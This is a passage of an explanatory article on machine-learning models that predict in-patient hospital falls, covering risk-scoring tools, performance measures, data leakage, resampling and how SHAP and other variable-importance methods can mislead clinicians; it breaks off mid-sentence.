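# Explaining predictions of in-patient falls: which variables drive the model, and whether clinicians can rely on the answer

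## Hospital falls, prediction models and what an explanation can tell

An in-patient fall occurs when a patient unintentionally comes to rest on the floor or another lower level during a hospital stay. Falls are among the most common harms to hospital patients, and nurses have long tried to predict who is likely to fall, mostly with short checklists. Researchers now also train statistical models on the electronic records of past patients. The more complex models are hard to interpret, so researchers often add a calculation that lists which items in the record most influenced a given prediction, such as the patient's age or a sleeping tablet. They call this list an explanation. Hospitals predict pressure injuries, delirium, sepsis and sudden deterioration in much the same way.

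Few hospital stays include a fall, but reported rates vary widely between hospitals. Unbeck, Sterner and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and consequences of falls, and preventive interventions in hospitalised patients*, had trained reviewers read 1,232 records from a Swedish teaching hospital. They estimated that 1.9% of stays included a fall and that the hospital had 4.9 falls per 1,000 patient days. Sixty per cent of the falls caused no documented harm and most of the others caused minor harm, though the reviewers also counted 15 fractures among 714 falls. More than half of the first falls happened within three days of admission. Unbeck and colleagues cite other studies with rates from 0.41 to 16.9 falls per 1,000 patient days. Two large studies found lower rates than the Swedish one. *Evaluating Nursing Care Quality Through Inpatient Falls*, a Finnish registry study, reports 1.88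 falls per 1,000 patient days. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, report 1.5 for three Johns Hopkins hospitals in the United States, where 0.92% of stays included a fall. Some of the difference is probably due to method, since the Swedish reviewers read every entry in the record, while many hospitals count only the incident reports that staff file.

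### Scoring risk at the bedside

Nurses using the Morse Fall Scale, which Janice Morse developed in 1989, score patients on six items: a fall in the past three months, more than one diagnosis, use of a walking aid, an intravenous line or high-risk drug, gait and mental state. Totals range from 0 to 125, and 45 or more counts as high risk, according to *Identifying subtypes and determinants of fall risk perception in older adults*. STRATIFY, a British tool for elderly in-patients, has five factors and a usual cut-off of 2. The Hendrich II model takes three to five minutes to fill in. The Johns Hopkins tool has 18 yes/no items on age, cognition, elimination, fall history, equipment, medication and mobility. Nurses complete it once per shift, and its cut-offs of 6 and 13 separate low, moderate and high risk. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues point out that those cut-offs were not derived from data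 on who fell.

These forms are known to flag too many people. In *Predictive Validity of the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool*, a study of older patients in stroke rehabilitation, a cut-off of 6 flagged 83% of the patients who fell, but also 74% of those who did not. Of every 100 patients flagged, 8 fell. Unbeck and colleagues found that the Downton index, the form that Swedish guidance prefers, flagged 69% of fallers and 39% of non-fallers in their sample. When so many patients on a ward are labelled high-risk, the label no longer helps a nurse decide whom to watch.

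In an early study cited in *Evaluation of Reliability and Validity of the Hendrich II Fall Risk Model*, STRATIFY correctly classified 93% of patients who fell and 88% of those who did not. NICE's *Falls* (2024), a draft evidence review from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, reports pooled figures of only 54% and 70% from seven hospital studies. The finished guideline, NICE's *Falls* (2025), recommends against using fall risk prediction tools at all. It recommends that staff offer a full assessment to every in-patient aged 65 or over, and to those aged 50 to 64 with a risk factor. The 20 guidelines compared in *Hospital falls clinical practice guidelines* no longer recommend scored screening tools either.

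The NICE committee objected to scoring tools partly because they sort people into high and low risk without indicating what to do next. Its members also agreed that nobody can predict a fall with any accuracy. If they are right, this second objection applies to machine-learning models as much as to paper forms.

### What a classifier does

A classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a patient belongs to a class, here "will fall". Its inputs, called explanatory variables or features, are items of patient information such as age or a drug prescription. Researchers fit the model to records of past patients who are known to have fallen or not, adjusting it until its probabilities match those outcomes as closely as possible.

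In *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Falls*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built models using data from 342 older patients who had fallen in a Chinese hospital and 684 who had not. They began with 64 variables and kept eight: dizziness, epilepsy, a fall in the past three months, walking assistance, emergency admission, the Morse score, the modified Barthel Index (which measures how independently a patient manages daily tasks) and the number of catheters and similar tubes.

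Many classifiers do their adding-up in log-odds rather than in probability. If a patient's probability of falling is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Logistic regression, the simplest common classifier, multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and sums:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Clinicians who are shown these sums need to know that the unit is log-odds, because the same contribution changes the probability by different amounts for different patients. A patient with a 1% probability of falling has log-odds of about −4.6, and a variable that contributes +1 raises the probability to 2.7%. For a patient at 50%, whose log-odds are 0, the same contribution raises it to 73%. A reader who takes the +1 for a percentage will get both changes wrong.

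A global explanation describes the model over all patients, while a local one describes a single patient's prediction. Yang and colleagues produced both with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the variables. Globally, the strongest signs of a high prediction were a Morse score of 45 or more, not being in a wheelchair or bedridden, and a Barthel score below the maximum of 100. The explanation for a single patient can look quite different. Epilepsy is one of the final eight variables, but only 13 of the 719 patients in the training data had it, so it adds almost nothing to the prediction for nearly everyone else.

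### Measuring a prediction

Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will fall. A model raises an alert for 50 patients, and 6 of those 50 fall.

| | Fell | Did not fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| No alert | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of fallers whom the model alerts on, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of alerted patients who do fall, 6 out of 50, or 12%. Accuracy is nearly useless for something this rare, because the model classifies about 952 patients in 1,000 correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would classify about 990 correctly.

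If the Johns Hopkins tool performed as in the stroke-rehabilitation figures above, nurses in this imaginary hospital would flag about 740 patients to catch 8 fallers, a precision of roughly 1%. A real model can do much better. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* (Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on records from a large German university hospital. At an alert threshold of 8% predicted probability, it flagged 4.9% of the test patients and caught 1,450 of 2,164 fallers, a recall of 67%. Its precision was 15.9%, or about six patients to review for each one who falls. Raising the threshold to 50% lifted precision to about 81% and cut recall to about 16%.

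Those figures overstate the model's performance, though, because it used data from the whole stay. When the researchers restricted it to data from the first 24 hours, which is all a nurse has on the day after admission, recall at the 8% threshold dropped to 10.2% and precision to 9.1%.

Precision also depends on how common falls are. Yang and colleagues report a precision of about 50%, but they had built a dataset in which one patient in three fell. Their model caught 87% of fallers and wrongly alerted on 44% of the other patients. At those rates, precision would be 2% in the hospital with 10 fallers per 1,000 patients.

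AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random faller above a random non-faller, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 10 fallers and 990 non-fallers make 9,900 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.8 means that the faller has the higher predicted probability in 7,920 of them. In the evidence review from NICE, the Morse scale scored 0.56 among stroke rehabilitation patients in Canada and 0.80 among acute neurological patients in Korea, which suggests that a result from one ward may not hold on another.

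A higher AUROC does not guarantee that a ward catches more fallers. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* (Mordiffi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a model in Singapore with the four-item checklist that nurses there already used. The model had the better AUROC, 0.79 against 0.65. At the chosen cut-offs, however, the checklist caught 58% of the fallers and the model 46%. The model raised fewer false alarms, flagging 14% of non-fallers against the checklist's 28%.

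AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision over all alert thresholds. It is a much stricter measure than AUROC, and random guessing would score about the proportion of patients who fall. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of In-Hospital Falls in Adult Inpatients* (Nishino, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2025) reports on 83,917 older patients in Japan, 2.6% of whom fell. The best model had a respectable AUROC of 0.787, but its AUPRC was 0.112, which is about four times better than guessing and still means that most alerts are false.

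The last measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Nishino and colleagues checked it by grouping test patients by predicted probability. One of their models was well calibrated: 0.9% of the patients with a predicted probability below 2% fell, 3.0% of those between 2% and 5%, 7.9% of those between 5% and 10%, and 13.8% of those at 10% or more. The AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how patients are ranked and would stay the same if every probability were doubled. Calibration matters for a local explanation because the explanation divides the predicted number among the variables, so if that number is twice too high, the contributions add up to the wrong total. This can happen with rare events because researchers often increase the share of fallers in the training data to help fit the model, which inflates the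 predicted probabilities. Nishino and colleagues raised the share to 20% and then applied a correction.

### One walking aid, three questions

Suppose a screen shows a nurse that a patient's predicted risk of falling is high and that "uses a walking aid" contributed to the prediction. This shows only that the model used that variable, but the nurse may also take it to mean that using a walking aid is associated with falling, or that changing the patient's use of one would prevent a fall.

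In the model that Yang and colleagues built, using a walker, crutches or a cane raised the predicted risk, while using a wheelchair or being confined to bed lowered it. The contribution assigned to the walking aid depends on which other variables are in the model. The Morse score, another of the eight variables, already includes points for walking aids, so some of the same information can reach the prediction through that score, and the amount shown under "walking aid" may be too small. If the researchers had left the walking aid out of the model, its contribution would have been zero, although the patients who used one would have fallen just as often.

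Counting falls is enough to show whether those patients do fall more often. They might, because staff give walking aids to people who are unsteady. The answer also depends on whom they are compared with. Yang and colleagues suggest that bedridden patients and wheelchair users fall less because they do few of the activities during which people fall, so almost anyone who walks looks risky next to them.

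None of this means that taking the walking aid away would help. Walking aids make up 243 of the 1,933 preventive measures that Unbeck and colleagues list from their Swedish records, and the standard precautions at Johns Hopkins include making sure that patients can use assistive devices safely. A nurse who took the aid away because of its contribution to the prediction would be removing a precaution. Acting on the wheelchair result would be worse, since it amounts to keeping people in bed, and the NICE committee wants in-patients to stay as active as possible so that they do not lose strength and fall. These studies cannot establish how many falls walking aids prevent, because none of them gave the aids out at random, and Unbeck and colleagues say that it is hard to isolate the effect of any single measure.

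Precautions also distort the records in another way. In the Swedish sample, 55% of fallers had at least one documented preventive measure, against 19% of non-fallers. This is probably because nurses take precautions with the patients they already worry about and add more after a fall, not because prevention causes falls. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues describe the opposite distortion. When a precaution works, a patient who would have fallen is recorded as a non-faller, and a model fitted to those data will underestimate the risk of similar patients.

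### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Yang and colleagues write that SHAP lets health care providers understand the model's predictive process and trust its predictive power. They tested the model on records but did not test the explanations with nurses or doctors. It is also unclear whether trust is the right goal.

Trust is a feeling, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Acceptance means doing what an alert suggests, such as putting an alarm mat by the bed. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In the hospital with 50 alerts, a nurse who acts on every alert and on nothing else shows full acceptance, but 44 patients get a precaution they did not need and four who will fall get none. A colleague who dismisses 20 of the false alerts and watches two of the patients the model missed accepts fewer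 alerts but relies on the model more appropriately. If an explanation led that colleague to stop making these corrections, trust and acceptance would both rise while care got worse.

Clinicians' reliance on fall predictions is hard to measure. A patient with a true risk of 12% will most likely not fall, but that does not make the alert a mistake, and some patients do not fall because a nurse acted on the alert. Researchers can therefore judge reliance only over many patients, or in staged cases where they already know the right answer.

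## How a patient record becomes variables and outcomes

Before a model can estimate a patient's risk of falling, researchers have to turn each record into a row of numbers, with a column for each explanatory variable and one for the outcome, usually 1 for a fall and 0 for no fall. A variable's contribution describes how the model used those numbers and cannot correct errors in them. If one patient's row covers two weeks in hospital and another's covers two days, the contributions will reflect that difference too, and the nurse will not be able to see it on the screen.

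### Who counts as a faller

The outcome also depends on a choice of definition. In *Predictive Factors and the Predictive Scoring System for Falls*, a study of 13,725 patients at Shizuoka General Hospital in Japan, 3.6% of patients fell if every reported incident counted, but 2.4% if only incidents of level 2 or higher on the hospital's scale counted. A model fitted to the stricter definition would treat a third of the people who fell as non-fallers, and its variables' contributions would describe the more serious incidents.

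Researchers also choose which non-fallers to include. Kwon, Chang and Kwon (2023), in *A Clinical Data Warehouse Analysis of Risk Factors for Inpatient Falls*, compared 292 fallers with 1,162 non-fallers at a South Korean hospital, so one patient in five in their data had fallen. They matched the two groups on age, sex and clinical department. Matching is a sensible way to look for other risk factors, but a model trained on such data would assign almost no contribution to age, because the two groups are equally old by design. Age still matters on the ward. In the records Schulte-Althoff and colleagues used from the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, fallers were on average 19 years older than the other patients.

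### Where each patient's data stop

The most basic mistake is to give the model a variable that contains the answer. This is a form of leakage, in which the training data include information that nobody would have at the moment of prediction. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing a fall risk prediction model for hospitalized patients using machine learning*, used a public dataset from Fukushima Medical University Hospital in Japan that has a column for the day on which each patient fell. The column is zero for everyone who did not fall, so a model that used it would score almost perfectly in testing but be useless on a ward. Kang and colleagues removed it, along with length of stay, since a fall can keep a patient in hospital longer.

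The Charité data cover 932,102 patients treated between 2016 and 2022, of whom 10,443 fell. To prevent leakage, Schulte-Althoff and colleagues cut each faller's record at the first fall, so that the model could not use information such as a head scan that staff ordered because of the fall. For patients who never fell, they kept everything up to discharge. They combined all of a patient's stays into a single row.

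The cut removes the consequences of the fall, but it leaves the two groups with records of different lengths. That affects any variable that builds up during a stay, such as "has had a CT scan" or "has had physiotherapy". Suppose every patient has a 5% chance of a CT scan each day, and scans have nothing to do with falling. If the fallers fall on day 3 and the others go home on day 10, 14% of the fallers and 40% of the others will have had a scan, and the model will probably treat scans as a sign of low risk. If the fallers fall on day 14 instead, 51% of them will have had one, and scans will seem to raise the risk.

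Both patterns occur in real hospitals. In the Swedish records, most first falls came early in the stay. In the Fukushima data, the median fall came on day 14, while the median patient who did not fall had left by day 10.

Several of the strongest predictors in the Charité model accumulate with time in hospital, including physiotherapy orders and a group of procedure codes for "complex treatment". Patients who fell had an average of 8.9 recorded procedures, compared with 1.9 for those who did not. Illness must explain much of that gap, but time in hospital probably explains some of it, since a patient with many long stays collects more codes and has more days on which to fall.

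Late coding makes this worse, because Charité staff sometimes enter a diagnosis code only at the end of a stay. A patient with diabetes who goes home without falling then has diabetes in their data row, while one who falls on day 4 may not, because the code was entered after the cutoff. This would make diabetes look slightly protective. The hospital dates procedures more precisely for billing, which may be one reason they rank so high in the model.

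Schulte-Althoff and colleagues built a second model to check how much their results depended on the long windows. It used only data from the first 24 hours after admission and predicted any later fall during that stay.

| | Data up to the fall or discharge | First 24 hours only |
|---|---|---|
| One row stands for | a patient | an admission |
| AUROC | 0.946 | 0.798 |
| AUPRC | 0.357 | 0.053 |
| AUPRC from guessing | 0.012 | 0.012 |

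The full-window model did about 31 times better than guessing on AUPRC, and the 24-hour model about 4.5 times better. Unequal windows cannot account for the whole drop. The 24-hour model also lacks the test results and signs of deterioration that appear later, which are legitimate evidence, and its analysis had to leave out the 1,329 of 6,733 falls that happened within the first 24 hours. The comparison does not separate these causes, but it does mean that the contributions from the full-window model, and the risk profiles the team derived from them, rest partly on variables that are still empty when a nurse first plans a patient's care.

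Testing on new patients does not reveal the problem. When the researchers trained the model on earlier years and tested it on patients from 2022, the AUROC was 0.953, as high as before, but the 2022 records also stopped at the fall or at discharge.

A safer design makes the same prediction at comparable times for every patient. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive-care model that predicts, once every 24 hours, whether a patient will die within the next 48 hours. Its data cover 61,203 patient days from 9,786 patients, and each row contains only what staff knew by that day. A fall model could work in the same way, and each variable's contribution to a prediction would then refer to the coming days rather than to a whole stay that has already ended.

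### When a missing record is informative

Nursing assessments, such as those of mobility, gait and medication, were missing for 76% of the Charité patients. This was mostly because staff did not start routine nursing documentation for patients they judged fit and independent at admission. An empty field therefore often means that a nurse thought the patient was doing well.

Schulte-Althoff and colleagues measured how much the nursing variables improved the model by refitting it with different sets of variables. Without any nursing variables, the AUPRC was 0.273. Adding yes/no columns for whether nurses had documented each item, without what they had written, raised it by 0.024, and adding the content of the assessments raised it by a further 0.067. (The total is slightly above the main model's 0.357, presumably because of the refitting.) So about a quarter of the nursing records' contribution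 came from whether items had been documented. The AUROC was 0.944 without the nursing variables and rose by only about 0.005 with all of them included.

A contribution from such a column is hard to explain to a nurse. If the screen lists "gait assessment documented" as a reason for high risk, that reason mostly reflects a colleague's judgement at admission. The column also depends on local habits. If the Charité began assessing every patient, the column would be 1 for everyone, and the model would predict a higher risk for many fit patients whose condition had not changed.

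Filling the empty fields with "no impairment" makes things worse, because the model then gets the same value for a patient whom a nurse examined and found steady as for one whom nobody examined. Separate columns that record whether an assessment was documented at least distinguish the two. Dropping incomplete records is not much better. The Shizuoka researchers excluded 3,090 of 24,932 in-patients because records of known risk factors were missing. If staff there also write less about fit patients, the remaining sample was frailer than the hospital's patients as a whole.

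### Precautions as predictors

Some variables record what staff did about a patient's risk. Kang and colleagues started with 26 variables for 9,470 Fukushima patients, 230 of whom fell, and ended with nine. Seven are familiar: age group, a history of falls, wheelchair use, hypnotic drugs, psychotropic drugs, and how much help the patient needs to stand and, apparently, to use the toilet. The other two are planned surgery and something called a "remote caring system". A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.795 on patients set aside for testing.

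Of the 75 patients with the remote caring system, 9 (12%) fell, compared with 2.4% of the 9,391 without it. Staff probably reserved the system for patients they were already worried about, as with the preventive measures in the Swedish records, so the fivefold difference doesn't show that remote care causes falls.

Kang and colleagues do not explain what the system is. They report that 75 patients had it and 9,391 did not, and give exactly the reverse counts for bed sensors. A hospital is unlikely to have fitted sensors to 99% of its patients' beds. More likely, somebody reversed the labels and the two columns describe the same 75 patients, perhaps even the same device. The researchers dropped the bed sensor before the final model, so a clinician could not spot the problem from the SHAP plot.

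Precautions can be worth keeping in a model that is only meant to rank patients under current care, because a nurse's worry is useful evidence and a precaution may be the only record of it. They cause problems when staff act on the explanation. If a nurse started remote care because of an alert, the patient's predicted risk would rise further, and withdrawing remote care would lower it.

Planned surgery, by contrast, is associated with fewer falls. Of the patients with a planned operation, 1.6% fell, against 3.0% of the others. Kang and colleagues call it a protective factor and suggest that these patients may be in better general health. If so, planned surgery only identifies patients who were already less likely to fall and does not itself protect them. These patients may also go home sooner, which would give them fewer days on which to fall. Removing length of stay was right because of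 leakage, but planned surgery may now act as a proxy for it.

### Changing the share of fallers

Researchers can raise the share of fallers in the training data in several ways. In random undersampling they discard non-fallers at random until the two groups are closer in size, and in random oversampling they add copies of fallers. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates synthetic fallers. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. For each faller, the program finds the most similar other fallers, usually five. It subtracts the faller's values from those of one of these neighbours, multiplies the difference by a random number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the faller's values.

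If SMOTE combines a faller aged 70 on four drugs with another aged 80 on eight, a random number of 0.3 gives a synthetic patient aged 73 on 5.2 drugs. If only the older faller uses a walking aid, that variable, coded 0 or 1 in real patients, becomes 0.3. Developers can round such values or use a version of SMOTE made for mixed data, but Andersen and colleagues warn that the method can still produce combinations that do not occur in real patients.

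Kang and colleagues used a variant called SMOTE-ENN, which also deletes cases that lie too close to the other group, and they chose their final variables after applying it. Their training data contained about 184 real fallers and 7,400 non-fallers, so making the groups equal would take about 39 synthetic fallers for every real one. Only nine fallers in the whole dataset had remote care. About seven would have been in the training data, and perhaps a few hundred rows would have been based on them. That may have helped remote care, a device used for 75 people, remain among the nine final variables.

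Oversampling before splitting the data for testing is another form of leakage, because near-copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* simulates this with purely random data, on which no model can do better than an AUROC of 0.5. Models looked far better than that when SMOTE came before the split, and scored about 0.5 when it came after. Kang and colleagues set their test patients aside first, so this leakage does not affect their 0.795.

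Even when the order is right, resampling changes the baseline for SHAP values. Suppose 1% of patients fall and one patient's variables together add 2 to the log-odds. From a baseline of 1%, the prediction is 7%, and SHAP divides the difference of 6 percentage points among the variables. If the researchers undersample until half the patients are fallers, and use those data as the reference group, the baseline becomes 50% and the same patient's prediction becomes 88%, so SHAP divides 38 points. The total in log-odds is still 2, because random undersampling changes little except the constant term in a logistic regression on a large dataset. But the SHAP values for the Charité model, like those in many other studies, are in probability units, in which the same walking aid can look six times as important.

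There is a standard correction for the probability:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,s}$$

Here $r$ is the real fall rate divided by the rate in the training data, and $s$ is the same ratio for not falling. For the patient above, $r$ is 0.02 and $s$ is 1.98, and the formula corrects 88% to 7%. But if the developers calculated the SHAP values before the correction, the contributions on the screen still correspond to 88%.

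The formula assumes that resampling changed only the number of fallers, but SMOTE also changes their characteristics. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the formula did not improve calibration in SMOTE-trained models. Refitting the probabilities to real patients not used in training did improve it.

The errors can be very large if left uncorrected. In one of the ten clinical datasets that Andersen and colleagues tested, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. One model trained after undersampling to equal groups overstated the odds of diabetes by a factor of about 30.

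It is less clear whether resampling also changes which variables look important. Liu compared the SHAP ranking of 48 variables before and after SMOTE and found it almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But the comparison used a single credit-scoring dataset in which 30% of cases already belonged to the rarer class, so SMOTE changed the data much less than it would with falls.

Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, found nearly the opposite in British primary-care records, where about 0.6% of patients had lung cancer. They trained one model on equal numbers of patients with and without cancer and others on more realistic mixtures, then compared the ten variables with the largest SHAP values for each of 100 patients. Fewer than 10% of the variables held the same position in the lists from the balanced model and the model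 trained at the natural cancer rate. For one patient, smoking contributed 0.16 in the balanced model and 0.05 in the other.

A flaw in the experiment is that Rai and colleagues kept every training set at 13,460 patients, so the balanced set contained 6,730 people with cancer and the set with the natural rate only 82. A model trained on 82 cases will have an unstable ranking whatever the balance. Comparing exact positions in the ranking is also a strict test, and given the arithmetic above, contributions should shrink when the baseline falls. The experiment shows that explanations can change a great deal, but not how much of the change is due to resampling.

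Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2023) provide broader evidence in *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, although they did not use SHAP. They applied six balancing methods and three types of model to 21 real datasets and to simulated ones. For each variable, they plotted how the average prediction changes with its value, then measured how much balancing changed the curve's shape, ignoring any overall shift up or down. The shapes did change, by an amount that depended on the method and the model. In the simulations, they changed more when the rarer class was rarer, and undersampling had the most effect on XGBoost, a model built from many small decision trees, and the least on logistic regression. However, the real datasets contained only continuous variables, while fall records consist largely of yes/no items.

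Nishino and colleagues balanced their data only partially. *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (2024) tested partial balancing and found no significant difference between balancing ratios in how much the order of variables changed. This is weak evidence that the ratio makes no difference, but it gives no reason to think that milder balancing preserves the explanation.

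Researchers can also rebalance the data at the explanation stage. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compares SHAP plots for a group of patients of whom 8.8% had the outcome with plots for a group of whom half did. An outlying chloride value was visible only in the balanced version, so the paper recommends balancing. This seems reasonable for a researcher checking a model, but a nurse probably wants to know how a patient differs from the others on the ward, where fewer than half the patients fall.

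In most cases researchers could avoid the problem by not resampling. Andersen and colleagues found no general improvement in AUROC from any of the three methods across their ten datasets. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues attribute the apparent benefit of resampling to the usual practice of raising an alert only when predicted risk exceeds 50%. They predicted ovarian cancer in women with a tumour, 20% of whom had a malignant one. At the 50% threshold, a model trained on the original data caught 31% of the cancers. Resampling raised that to around 70%, but so did lowering the threshold to 19% without resampling. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues also avoided SMOTE and examined lower alert thresholds instead.

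## Ranking variables over all patients

Researchers usually want to know which of a model's variables matter most over all patients. They can rank the variables in several ways, which can produce quite different lists from the same records. Some methods measure how well a variable predicts falls by itself, some measure its weight in the model, and some measure how much worse the model predicts without it.

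### An early attempt in Osaka

In *Medical Incident Prediction Through Analysis of Electronic Medical Records Using Machine Learning*, Yanagisawa, Premachandra and colleagues (2021) used the records of 103,199 in-patients at Osaka Medical and Pharmaceutical University Hospital, 1,213 of whom fell. Each patient had 172 variables, such as age, weight, department, drugs and diagnoses. The researchers call the paper a work in progress and the experiments rough, but they published the counts of true and false alerts, so readers can check what the accuracy figures mean.

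The researchers compared four algorithms. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine both use a weighted sum of the variables. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and k-nearest neighbours classifies a patient from the most similar past patients. For the first test, the researchers combined all 1,213 fallers with 1,213 randomly chosen non-fallers and set aside a tenth of these patients for testing. Gradient boosting did best, with accuracy and recall both at 83%. The reported percentages imply about 97 true alerts and 22 false ones.

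In the second experiment they trained on balanced data again but tested on 10,320 patients, of whom only 129 had fallen. Gradient boosting caught 98 of the 129 and raised 3,053 false alerts, a precision of 3.1%, or 31 false alerts for every true one. Alerting on every patient would have given a precision of 1.25%. The model did somewhat worse at recognising non-fallers than in the first test (70% against 83%), but its precision fell mostly because there were now 79 non-fallers for every faller. At its earlier rates for recognising fallers and non-fallers, its precision would still have been only about 6%.

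When the researchers balanced the training data with SMOTE, gradient boosting flagged none of the 10,320 patients, which gave it the highest accuracy in the paper, 98.8%.

### One variable at a time

The simplest way to rank variables is to build a separate model from each one and compare how well the models predict falls. This measures how useful each variable would be to a nurse who knew nothing else about the patient.

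Yanagisawa and colleagues did this for only some of the 172 variables because they did not have time for the rest. They kept those that reached a recall above 80% and a precision above 1.3% with at least one algorithm. Age, operation time, anaesthesia time and department stood out. The researchers also name long hospital stays in the text, but their results table has no row for length of stay. Diabetes and peripheral nerve disorder, which they had expected to matter, were not among the variables they kept.

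The selection rule largely determined in advance that diabetes would appear to matter less than department. A model with one yes/no variable can alert either on the patients who have the characteristic or on those who do not. Gynaecology patients made up 2.2% of the fallers and 10.0% of the other patients, so the gynaecology model must have alerted on every patient outside gynaecology. That gave it a recall of 97.7% and a precision of 1.35%.

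All ten yes/no variables on the list were less common among fallers. A risk factor could pass only if more than 80% of fallers had it, and few diagnoses are that common. If 25% of fallers and 12% of other patients had diabetes, alerting on diabetes would have a precision of 2.4%, better than any variable on the Osaka list, but it would fail because its recall would be only 25%. The researchers say that many of the expected variables failed because of false alerts, but the recall rule would probably have excluded them anyway.

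The list includes age in years and age in months as separate variables. They carry the same information, but one scored a precision of 1.55% and the other 1.38%. That gap is more than half the range of the whole list, which runs from 1.30% to 1.58%, so the order within the list means very little.

When a model uses only one variable, that variable's score also reflects other variables correlated with it. Long operations need long anaesthesia, for example, so the two durations each get full credit for mostly the same information. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing groups of related variables. *Evaluation of the Importance of Stopping Elderly Accidents, Deaths, and Injuries* describes five random forests, each using one group of measurements. Fear of falling reached 76% accuracy, strength 72%, balance 68%, gait 66% and fall history 63%. The study had only 24 participants, so the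 paper rightly treats this order as preliminary.

### Coefficients and odds ratios

In logistic regression, a variable's coefficient is its fixed weight $b$. Papers usually report the odds ratio, $e^b$, which multiplies the odds of falling when the variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. *In-hospital fall prediction using machine learning algorithms and the Morse fall scale* (Choi, Choi and Park, 2023) compared 156 stroke patients who fell in a South Korean hospital with 934 who did not. Degenerative spinal disease had an odds ratio of 4.30 (a coefficient of 1.46), so it raises a predicted risk of 1% to 4.2%.

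A coefficient compares patients who are alike in every other variable in the model, so it can disagree sharply with a single-variable model. In the stroke data, 85.9% of fallers and 84.8% of non-fallers were mentally alert, which makes alertness useless by itself. In the regression, though, it had an odds ratio of 0.35, cutting the odds of falling by about two thirds. Albumin, a blood protein that falls with illness and poor nutrition, even changed direction. Fallers had a slightly lower average level, but the regression gave an odds ratio of 1.47 for each additional gram per decilitre, so a higher level meant a higher predicted risk. (The confidence interval, 0.98 to 2.21, just includes no effect.)

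The size of a coefficient also depends on the variable's unit. Body mass index had an odds ratio of 0.95 per point, which is much closer to 1 than 4.30 is, but a ten-point difference multiplies the odds by 0.60. Researchers therefore have to put the variables on a common scale before ranking the coefficients.

Correlated variables make coefficients unstable. If two columns are nearly identical, a large weight on one and a small weight on the other predict almost as well as the reverse, so a few patients can determine which column gets the larger weight. Mordiffi and colleagues warn of this in their own model in Singapore, a support vector machine with 325 weights, many of them for related drugs and diagnoses.

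A rare condition can rank first, because a coefficient does not depend on how many patients have the condition. Only 41 of the 1,090 patients in the Korean study had degenerative spinal disease, so its estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.95 to 9.49.

### Impurity importance in tree models

A variable in a random forest or gradient boosting model has no single weight, because it may appear in hundreds of branches with different cut-offs. The usual substitute is impurity importance, which adds up how much each variable helped separate fallers from non-fallers during training.

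One common measure of a group's impurity is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of fallers. It is 0.5 when half the group fell and 0 when everybody or nobody did. Suppose a branch holds 100 training patients, 50 of whom fell, and the program splits them by walking aid. Of the 40 with an aid, 30 fell, so that group's impurity is 0.375. Of the 60 without one, 20 fell, so that group's impurity is 0.444. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.417, and the program credits the walking aid with the reduction of 0.083. It weights each reduction by the number of patients in the branch, adds up each variable's reductions over all the trees, and usually rescales the totals so that the variables' scores sum to 1.

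*Post-surgical fall risk prediction* reports the highest scores for the kind of admission (0.211) and age (0.159). Diastolic blood pressure scored 0.060 and the use of assistive devices 0.045, but this doesn't show that blood pressure matters more, because the scoring favours variables with many values. The program tries every possible split, and a yes/no variable has only one while blood pressure has dozens. Some cut-off will separate the training patients a little by luck, so even a column of random numbers gets a positive score if it has enough different values.

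The same list has body mass index at 0.038 and body weight at 0.033. The two overlap heavily, so each probably scores lower than it would without the other. Together they would rank above blood pressure.

Impurity scores also come from the training patients, whom a forest can partly memorise. *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* (Ko, French and colleagues, 2026) reports a random forest for predicting blood clots in hospital that had an AUROC of 0.993 on the patients it was trained on and 0.886 on later ones. Any ranking based on the training patients credits variables for some patterns that did not recur in the later patients.

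Finally, the scores have no sign. A variable that marks patients at low risk of falling gets the same score as one that marks patients at high risk, if both separate the two groups equally well.

### Shuffling a variable or leaving it out

Permutation importance measures how much a trained model depends on a variable. The researcher records the model's performance on test patients, shuffles one variable's values among them, and measures again. If the AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.72 after the ages are shuffled, age has an importance of 0.08. The method works with any kind of model and needs no retraining. When it is run on test patients, it does not count a variable as important merely because it helped the model memorise the training data.

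Not everybody measures the drop in performance. *An efficient machine learning framework to identify important clinical features*, a study of clots in the lungs, defines the importance of variable $j$ as the average squared change in risk:

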